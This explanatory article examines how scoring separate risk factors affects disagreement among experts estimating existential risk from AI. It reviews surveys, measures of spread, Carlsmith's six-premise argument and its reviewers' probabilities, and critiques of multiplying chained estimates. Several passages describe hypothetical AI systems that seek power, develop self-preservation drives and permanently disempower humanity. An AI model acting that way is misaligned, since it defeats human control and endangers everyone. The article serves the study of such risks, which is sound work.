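# How scoring separate risk factors affects disagreement among AI risk experts

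## What structured scoring is and how disagreement is measured

AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their estimates range from near zero to near certainty. One proposed remedy is structured scoring, in which a study's organizer asks each expert for explicit numbers on separate parts of the risk, under fixed definitions, rather than for one overall figure (a holistic estimate). The experts then at least answer the same questions, and a reader can see where their answers differ.

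The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning authors since 2016. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Answers ranged from 0% to 100%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that among the 1,321 researchers who answered, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in what is apparently the same survey, the middle half of answers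 ran from 1% to 25%, with a median of 10%.

Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, so the true spread in the field could differ somewhat. Other samples show much the same division, however. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a further group declined to give a number because they thought too little is known. The gap widens further when an organizer picks people because they disagree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned camp predicted 20% and the skeptical camp 0.12%.

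### Two ways to split a risk

An organizer can ask experts to rate a risk's attributes, which are its likelihood, the severity of the harm, and the vulnerability of the people exposed to it. Each part of a risk that experts rate separately is a risk dimension. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 AI risks this way using a Delphi procedure, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Attributes describe different aspects of the same risk, and the organizer need not combine them. Some organizers multiply likelihood by severity to get an expected harm. Others keep the ratings separate, since there is no natural way to combine a vulnerability score on a five-point scale with a probability.

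The alternative is to estimate the steps of a causal chain, which is a form of decomposition. Here the parts are events that must all happen for the catastrophe to happen, and probability theory dictates how they combine. For three events,

P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁ and E₂),

where the bar means "given that". The second and third factors are conditional, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose E₃ is the failure of governments to contain a dangerous system. An expert should picture a world in which people have already built such a system and already lost control of it, then ask how governments would fare there. An expert who pictures today's world gives a number for a different question, and the product then has no clear meaning. A chain also covers a single route to disaster. If other routes exist, someone has to estimate those as well and add them in, allowing for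 overlap.

Short conditional estimates are already common. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Two forecasters who accept both figures can still reach totals that differ more than threefold. If, for simplicity, slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 90% likely gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%, while one who thinks it is 10% likely gets 2.8%. The published medians describe the typical expert in each scenario, so they don't show whether conditioning reduced disagreement within the panel.

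### Measuring spread

Spread is how far apart the experts' answers are, and the usual ways of measuring it can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest answers, so it depends entirely on two people. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, so quartiles of 1% and 25% give an interquartile range of 24 percentage points. The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean, and Kauk puts it at 23 percentage points for the 2023 respondents. Spread can also be expressed as a ratio between answers. The quartiles of the later survey differ by a factor of 25, and the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps differ by a factor of about 167.

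When probabilities are small, it matters a great deal whether disagreement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Estimates of 0.1% and 1% seem close because they are only 0.9 points apart, but the second is ten times the first. The expected harm also differs tenfold. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction corresponds to eight million expected deaths, and a 1% chance corresponds to eighty million. Someone deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost would reach quite different conclusions from the two estimates.

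Suppose five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 70%. The standard deviation is 26.6 percentage points, and the highest answer is 700 times the lowest. If scoring leads the most worried expert to come down from 70% to 40%, the standard deviation falls to 14.8 points, but the highest answer is still 400 times the lowest. If instead the least worried expert moves from 0.1% to 1%, the ratio falls from 700 to 70, but the standard deviation barely changes, to 26.5 points. When a paper reports only one of these measures, the choice can determine whether scoring appears to reduce disagreement a lot or hardly at all.

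Ratios also have defects. They don't work when an answer is zero, and a fair number of researchers answer zero. Kauk, who plots the answers on a logarithmic scale, has to draw everything at or below 0.1% on the bottom edge of the chart. Ratios also understate disagreement near 100%. An expert at 99% and one at 99.9% give almost the same probability of catastrophe, but the second gives humanity only a tenth of the first's chance of escape. Odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, treat probabilities near 0% and near 100% alike, and for small probabilities they are nearly the same as the probability itself. A sensible study would report spread both in percentage points and as a ratio or in odds, and would state beforehand which measure will be used to judge disagreement.

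### What the experts disagree about

People can give different numbers because they mean different things, believe different facts, hold different views of what causes what, or value outcomes differently. Scoring affects each of these differently.

Differences in definition are the easiest to find. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several researchers' personal estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates cover different periods and conditions, nobody can tell from them how far the three men disagree. Small changes in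 wording can matter even in a careful survey. Portfolio reports that the 2024 respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 as the corresponding date for the automation of every occupation. The surveyors do not know why two such similar questions produced answers 56 years apart.

AI Impacts assigned respondents at random to three versions of the extinction question, which gives some evidence of how much of the dispute over catastrophe comes from wording. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three versions produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across the versions. Wording had a real effect, at most roughly doubling the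 median, but answers from people who read the same version still ranged from 0% to 70%. Some of them may have understood "severe disempowerment" differently, so tighter definitions could reduce the disagreement further, though they seem unlikely to close most of the gap.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to sort the remainder. They analyzed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used several large language models to break each guest's statements into a conclusion and the premises behind it, including unspoken ones. They then labeled each premise as a definition, current fact, forecast, causal claim or evaluation. For existential risk, they paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and found that the conclusions directly contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In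 each contradictory pair, they used the models to look for root divergences, the points on which the two speakers would still disagree even if they settled everything else.

Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, forecasts 25.7%, current facts 19.0%, evaluations 11.1%, and definitions about 4%. Koçak and colleagues compare these shares with how often each type of premise appears in the arguments overall. Facts make up 38.6% of the premises, so the two sides disagree about them only half as often as one would expect by chance. Forecasts make up 10.7% of the premises but more than twice that share of the roots. Koçak and colleagues illustrate these disagreements by comparing the AI researcher Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capabilities will arrive gradually enough for safety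 measures to keep pace (a forecast) and whether a wide distribution of well-behaved AI systems would make failures recoverable (a causal claim). They also disagree about whether the historical record of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second attempt.

These shares deserve some caution because podcast guests are not a sample of AI experts, and counting divergences does not measure how much each one contributes to a gap between 1% and 50%. People also leave values and definitions unstated more often than facts. The models supplied many of these missing premises but could easily have missed some. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they checked only the extraction, which is easier than deciding what a disagreement is fundamentally about.

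Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, about two thirds of them academic researchers, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a five-point scale. The correlations between their answers revealed two camps. People who regard AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who regard it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives toward self-preservation to emerge and gave safety work priority. The camps overlap, since 43% of respondents called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, which means at least about a fifth agreed with both.

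Field also tested familiarity with the ideas behind the worry. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that capable systems will pursue certain sub-goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aim. (The paper's abstract describes this 21% as the people who had heard of the term, but 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.) Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% believed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the other respondents.

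Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may stem more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from rejection of its premises. The evidence for this is thin. Participants who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in that view), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and could not show that it changed their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, the passage might have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

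Scoring most directly reduces disagreement about definitions, because an organizer who asks for the probability of a stated event by a stated date removes most or all of that disagreement. It can also help with current facts by showing two experts that they hold different figures for something they could look up. Disagreements about forecasts and causes are harder to reduce. Koçak and colleagues expect the former to resolve as events occur and the latter to narrow through research and critical tests. Scoring can't replace those events or tests, but it can identify which forecast or causal mechanism deserves attention. Values should not affect a probability estimate, but they do affect a severity rating, since an expert has to decide whether permanent disempowerment is as bad as extinction, and evidence about AI can't settle that. If the podcast shares are even roughly right, definitions account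 for only a small part of the disagreement, and scoring can mainly reveal the rest rather than reduce it.

### Agreement on the total, disagreement on every factor

Two hypothetical experts estimate the likelihood of the same chain of events: someone builds AI far more capable than humans this century, people lose control of it, and they fail to regain control before the damage is permanent.

| Step | Expert A | Expert B | A divided by B |
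|---|---|---|---|
| Far more capable AI is built | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| People lose control, given that | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| They fail to regain it, given both | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

Both experts arrive at 2%, but they differ on every factor, and on two of them by eight or ten times. The differences cancel because the ratios in the last column multiply to exactly 1, so a survey that collected only the totals would show perfect agreement.

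The hidden disagreement affects how the experts respond to new evidence and how they would spend a safety budget. Suppose a developer announces a system that convinces both experts that the first step has happened. Each replaces the first factor with 1, so Expert A's estimate moves to 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% and Expert B's moves to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Whether the first step happens is a crux for B, the forecasting literature's term for a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question, but it hardly matters to A's estimate. Even before the announcement, the two would have spent a safety budget differently, because B sees much more to gain than A does from better means of recovering control.

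Pooling, which means combining several experts' numbers into one, can also misrepresent their views. If an analyst averages the two experts' answers for each factor and multiplies the averages, the result is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.275, or about 5.6%, far above either expert's own total. Averaging the two totals gives 2%, as does multiplying the geometric means of the factors (each the square root of the product of the two answers).

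The same arithmetic shows how scoring can find the source of a gap. On a logarithmic scale the gap between two totals is the sum of the gaps on the steps:

log(P_A / P_B) = log(a₁ / b₁) + log(a₂ / b₂) + log(a₃ / b₃).

If two experts' totals differ by a factor of 100, and their answers on one step differ by a factor of 50, that step accounts for most of the disagreement and the others can be examined later. For a whole group, the variance of the log totals equals the sum of the variances of the log answers on each step, plus twice the sum of the covariances between steps. Covariance is positive when people who answer high on one step tend to answer high on others, and negative when, as with A and B, high answers on one step go with low answers on others. Suppose experts typically differ from the middle answer on each of three steps by a factor of about three. If their answers on different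 steps are unrelated, their totals will typically differ from the middle by a factor of about seven. If the same people are always high and the same people always low, the factor is about thirty. Field's two camps suggest that real answers are closer to this second pattern, since views about goals, off-switches and catastrophe tend to go together. An expert who starts with an overall feeling about AI may also base the answer to each step on that feeling, in which case the separate scores contain less separate information than they appear to.

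### Narrowing, locating and hiding

Scoring narrows disagreement if it leaves experts closer together on the overall question than they would otherwise have been. It locates disagreement if it shows which risk dimensions account for the gap, whether or not the gap shrinks. It hides disagreement if the published result, usually a total or a pooled figure, suggests more agreement than the experts' scores contain. One exercise can have more than one of these effects. With experts A and B, the organizer would hide the disagreement by printing the 2% and locate it by printing the table.

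Narrower disagreement, the effect people usually hope for, is less valuable by itself than it sounds. Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 large language models and found a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, one-fifth of the standard deviation among human researchers. The models' answers clustered around 10%. Kauk does not regard these answers as independent judgments and thinks they probably echo the models' training data, including published expert polls. Human panelists can converge for similar reasons if they have all read the same report or seen the group's median. Showing that closer agreement comes with better calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, requires separate evidence.

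Showing that scoring narrowed disagreement requires knowing what the experts would have said without it. The best design is to divide similar experts at random into two groups and give both the same definition of the catastrophe, the same background material and the same amount of time. One group rates the separate factors before giving a total, and the other gives a total straight away. If the definitions differed, a narrower spread in the scoring group might come from clearer wording alone. The organizer should also record two totals for each person who scores, the product of the factors and the figure that person would state on reflection, because the two may differ. AI Impacts already assigns its respondents to different wordings at random, and could assign some of them to a scored version in the same way.

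Failing that, the organizer can ask the same experts for a holistic estimate before and after they score. This is weaker evidence, because other things can change the spread of answers in between. The experts may talk to one another, or see the group's replies and drift toward the middle. Some may drop out, as in Field's survey, where 87 of the 111 participants reached the final third. If those who leave hold unusual views, the spread shrinks even though no one has changed their mind. Opinion can also shift without any scoring, as when the AI Impacts median doubled between 2023 and 2024. A study that collects only scored answers, once, from one group, cannot show that scoring brought its experts closer together, though it can show where they disagree if it reports each person's answers on each part.

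## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

The best-known set of separate scores for a single AI catastrophe began with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which split the path to an AI takeover into six premises and gave a probability for each. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. The foundation asked other people to score the same premises, and most let it publish their answers, so readers can compare a dozen views step by step.

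### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands reasonably well what it would gain from power over people. If its objectives are faulty, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to seek that power. Each probability below is conditional on all the premises before it, and all the premises would have to come true by 2070.

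| Premise | Short name | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | Timelines | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | Incentives | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Alignment difficulty | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | High-impact failures | 65% |
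| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Disempowerment | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith briefly explained each number. He put alignment difficulty at only 40% because developers might train out most observable power-seeking and testing should expose many faulty systems before release. He put disempowerment at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far less severe than the end of human control.

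Multiplying the premises makes the 5% look firmer than it is. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but he published no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect powerful AI sooner or had become more worried about what it would do. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the premises to superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy on short-range questions. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith wrote that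 their lower numbers had made him somewhat more skeptical of his own view, but he had not moved heavily toward them, and he gave no new total.

Carlsmith said he used numbers because they convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people disagree productively. He warned that the premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market. Some of the differences between reviewers' estimates for single premises could therefore come from interpreting the premises differently, whereas permanent human disempowerment by 2070 is a fairly clear event.

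### The reviewers' answers

Carlsmith published twelve reviews, two of them anonymous, with a table of the reviewers' probabilities and main objections. A thirteenth reviewer, an economist, declined to make a review public in that form. Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021) told reviewers to read the report first, so they had seen Carlsmith's arguments and numbers before giving their own. This may have pulled some answers toward his. Four of the eleven reviewers who scored incentives separately gave exactly his 80%.

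The 21 superforecasters answered a very similar survey. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table lists the percentages from highest total to lowest, with the superforecasters' medians in one row.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
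|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | >77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
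| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous 2 | >99 | 50 | – | >80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | <0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Six of the twelve reviewers gave a total of 2% or less, and three gave 30% or more. The highest total is almost four million times the lowest. The reviewers are not a sample of the field, and they did not all answer at the same time. Carlsmith added Eli Lifland's review in October 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in July 2023. Nobody recorded what the reviewers thought before they read the report, so the table can show only where they differ.

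### Which premises carry the spread

Modest differences on each premise can produce a very large difference in the product. Assigning 0.8 to all six premises gives 26%, while assigning 0.5 gives 1.6%, so a factor of 1.6 on each premise becomes a factor of almost 17 in the product. Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner are a real example. Their answers differ by less than a factor of five on every premise, but their products are 44% for Kokotajlo and 0.5% for Aschenbrenner, a ratio of 84. On a logarithmic scale, disempowerment accounts for about 35% of that gap and timelines for another 25%.

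Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise, which is enough to divide the whole group's spread roughly among the six premises. One can calculate each premise's share by dividing the covariance between the log of its probability and the log of the total by the variance of the log total. This method includes covariances between premises as well as each premise's own variance, so the six shares add up to 100%.

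| Premise | Share, all nine reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

David Thorstad's estimates of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment dominate the first column. Without him, the spread is divided much more evenly among the steps, though alignment difficulty and disempowerment still account for half of it. Incentives account for almost none, perhaps partly because so many reviewers repeated Carlsmith's number. With so few reviewers, one more unusual one could change these shares substantially. The shares also depend on the logarithmic scale, since Thorstad's and Ben Garfinkel's estimates differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

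About half of the variance comes from covariances between answers on different premises, with or without Thorstad. Kokotajlo and Lifland are at or above Carlsmith on every premise, while Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel are at or below him on every one. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad, totals typically differ from the middle by a factor of about five, compared with about three if their answers on different premises were unrelated. This pattern fits the suspicion that people bring a general level of worry to every step, though it could also come from real beliefs that bear on several steps at once. For example, someone who expects early failures to give good warning has a reason to give lower probabilities for both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

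The superforecasters' medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they were more inclined than he was to expect powerful systems that are hard to align. But their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. The largest gap is on disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. They also gave only 40% to the premise that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that premise as largely a matter of ethics and was less willing to defer to forecasters on it.

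In two cases the table shows disagreement that isn't visible in the totals. David Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, both gave a total of 2%. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely to be feasible by 2070 but would be very dangerous if they were. The engineer thought they were very likely to be feasible by then but gave only a 10% chance that they would do a trillion dollars of damage. If both learned that APS systems had become feasible, and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's would stay below 3%.

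Estimates for a single premise can hide disagreement in the same way. Carlsmith and Kokotajlo look close on timelines, at 65% and 77%, because their estimates cover the whole period to 2070. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith gave APS systems a 20% chance by 2030, and Kokotajlo gave them 50%. Kokotajlo thought this difference hardly mattered for decisions, and Carlsmith thought it might. Carlsmith had also misread an argument of Kokotajlo's about how much extra computing power APS systems would need, and he accepted something close to it once they had cleared up the misunderstanding.

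Garfinkel and Carlsmith discovered in the same comments that they meant different things by "planning", which is part of the definition of an APS system. Garfinkel meant a system that can improve a decision by spending longer on it, as the Go program AlphaGo does when it searches through possible moves. Carlsmith also counted any system whose output depends on something like an internal simulation of what would happen. These exchanges are decent evidence that numbers make disagreement more productive, as Carlsmith hoped, but they did not bring the totals much closer together.

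### Do long chains push the total down?

The main objection to Carlsmith's method predates his report. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued that people who list many stages an event must pass through and multiply their probabilities tend to get a number that is far too low. He took his example from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at a little over 50% each multiply to 2%. Trump won the nomination, although one surprising result can't show that the estimate was unreasonable.

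Two separate mistakes could be at work, and one is failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver judged the later stages using his existing picture of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump get through the earlier ones. The error can be very large. Suppose there is an even chance that AI is hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step considered alone then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The true probability that all six happen is about 27%, because once the first step or two have happened, AI is probably hard to control. An expert who conditions properly would answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for each of the rest.

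The other mistake is a reluctance to give high probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and many careful people would have called such numbers overconfident. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get a six-step total above 53%, or a twenty-step total above 12%, whatever the evidence. Such habits can also make experts who agree about AI give different totals. If one writes 95% wherever the other writes 80%, their six-step totals differ by almost a factor of three. That could explain part, but not all, of the 84-fold gap between Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner.

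Some of the reviewers' remarks support the objection. Garfinkel wrote in the comments on the reviews that his 0.4% surprised him, because he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased him downward, and Carlsmith agreed this was possible. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65% and cited the multiple stage fallacy as a reason for the difference. The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, while their median for the whole chain was 1%. Part of that last difference may come from the arithmetic, since a product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

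In all three cases the holistic estimate is higher than the product, by a factor of 1.5 to about 5. These differences don't show which method is closer to the truth. Apart from Kokotajlo, every reviewer in the table who scored all six premises gave a total that matches the product to within rounding, so most of them seem to have simply multiplied. Their holistic estimates might have been higher and perhaps closer together.

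Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replied that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a direct guess at the conclusion hides it completely. He added that some events do require many conditions, and that a bias in one method does not make another better. He also restated the argument in three premises, giving 65% to timelines, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to a resulting catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original estimate. He then reworded the premises as statements that things would go well, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

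Carlsmith's point about hidden conjunctions is sound, but his restatements are weak evidence. He admitted that he had grown used to thinking in six premises, and he deliberately made the versions consistent. A better test would be to give the short and long versions to different people.

### Reviewers who reject the chain

Other critics object to the structure of the argument. A chain of steps covers only one route to catastrophe, and Carlsmith accepts that multiplying his six probabilities gives only a lower bound, even for takeovers by power-seeking AI before 2070. For example, people might deploy a dangerous system that doesn't look attractive, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's chain but 35–40% for an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

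In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number much too low. According to Carlsmith's summary of the review, Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right. The estimate depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival is treated as the outcome with many requirements. If catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance given the ones before, its probability is 1.6%. If survival needs four things to go right, each with a 70% chance given the ones before, the probability of survival is 24% and that of catastrophe is 76%.

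Critics can also misuse the reversed structure. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, which is to list many ways for an event to happen and slightly overestimate the probability of each. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a 40% chance that at least one occurs, but that chance is under 10% if the right figure for each is 1%.

Soares's objection also shows a limit of scoring by premise. He skipped incentives and merged the last three premises, so his answers don't fit the table's columns and are excluded from the calculation of shares, even though he gave the highest total. When experts disagree about which parts a risk has, an organizer who makes them all score the same parts will miss that disagreement or record it as unusually high or low numbers.

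### How a description changes a probability

Psychologists have a theory of why the choice of parts might affect people's judgment. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is

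P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support. Unpacking a description into specific cases usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. "Death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" tends to seem more likely than "death from natural causes", though the two are the same event.

Suppose an expert gives catastrophe a support of 1 and survival a support of 9, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 10%. That estimate can change without the expert learning anything new about AI. If someone lists several specific ways for humanity to survive, and this raises the support for survival to 19, the probability of catastrophe falls to 5%. If someone instead lists several routes to catastrophe, and this raises its support to 3, the probability rises to 25%.

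Carlsmith's chain resembles the first list, since each premise is a point at which events might turn out well. Soares's approach draws attention to the ways they might turn out badly. Support theory would therefore predict lower numbers from Carlsmith's format and higher ones from Soares's. The comparison is loose, because the theory describes direct judgments and Carlsmith multiplied conditional ones. The theory also gives no reason to think that the packed description produces the more accurate estimate, since people may have overlooked the possibilities that unpacking brings to mind.

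### Multiplying whole distributions of answers

Most of the totals so far come from multiplying one number per premise. Froolow, who works in health economics, multiplied whole distributions of answers in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk using a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. The modified version assumed that someone would invent AI with roughly human-level general ability and dropped the 2070 deadline. In each of 5,000 runs, a program picked one respondent's answer at random for each premise and multiplied the picks.

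More than half of the runs produced a risk below 3%, while 7.6% produced a risk above 35%. The results lean low because a single very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. Froolow summarized the runs with the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

The replies focused on that average. The arithmetic mean of the same runs is 9.65%, six times as high. One commenter noted that a 7.6% chance of facing a risk above 35% implies a total risk of at least 2.66%, which is more than Froolow's headline figure. Another, Ross, gave the example of a gambler who thinks a bet is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so a bet that wins $80 or loses $20 is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds is just under 10%, so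 a gambler who used it would turn the bet down.

Several commenters accepted the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable way to pool forecasts from equally well-informed people. But Froolow described the runs as worlds we might live in, which calls for an arithmetic mean of their probabilities. Froolow answered that the shape of the distribution mattered more than any average. A homeowner who knows that the wiring carries either a 1% or a 50% annual risk of fire, for example, should find out which before deciding what to do. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not support 1.6% as the overall probability.

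Another problem with picking each answer from a different person is that it breaks the links between one person's answers. The products of the nine complete sets of answers from Carlsmith's reviewers average 11.2%. Mixing their answers at random, as Froolow's program did with the survey, lowers the average to 5.6%, because the mixture rarely keeps Kokotajlo's or Lifland's high answers together. Most of the mixed sets also represent a combination of views that no reviewer holds.

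One commenter objected that the survey had the same bias as Carlsmith's chain of steps, but worse, because many respondents would give answers too close to 50% or fail to condition each answer on the earlier steps, and a few low answers could dominate the result. The commenter expected a survey of many separate routes to catastrophe to err in the other direction, and suggested asking experts to weight several models and averaging across them. Froolow agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure deserved its own study, but doubted that accounting for it would necessarily raise the estimate for this kind of catastrophe.

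## The Forecasting Research Institute's work with two opposed camps

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers worked alone when scoring his premises, and the few who debated him did so in written comments. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagreed about AI, given them weeks or months to argue, and measured how much their probabilities changed.

### The 2022 tournament

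The first project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists, including AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to share their best points.

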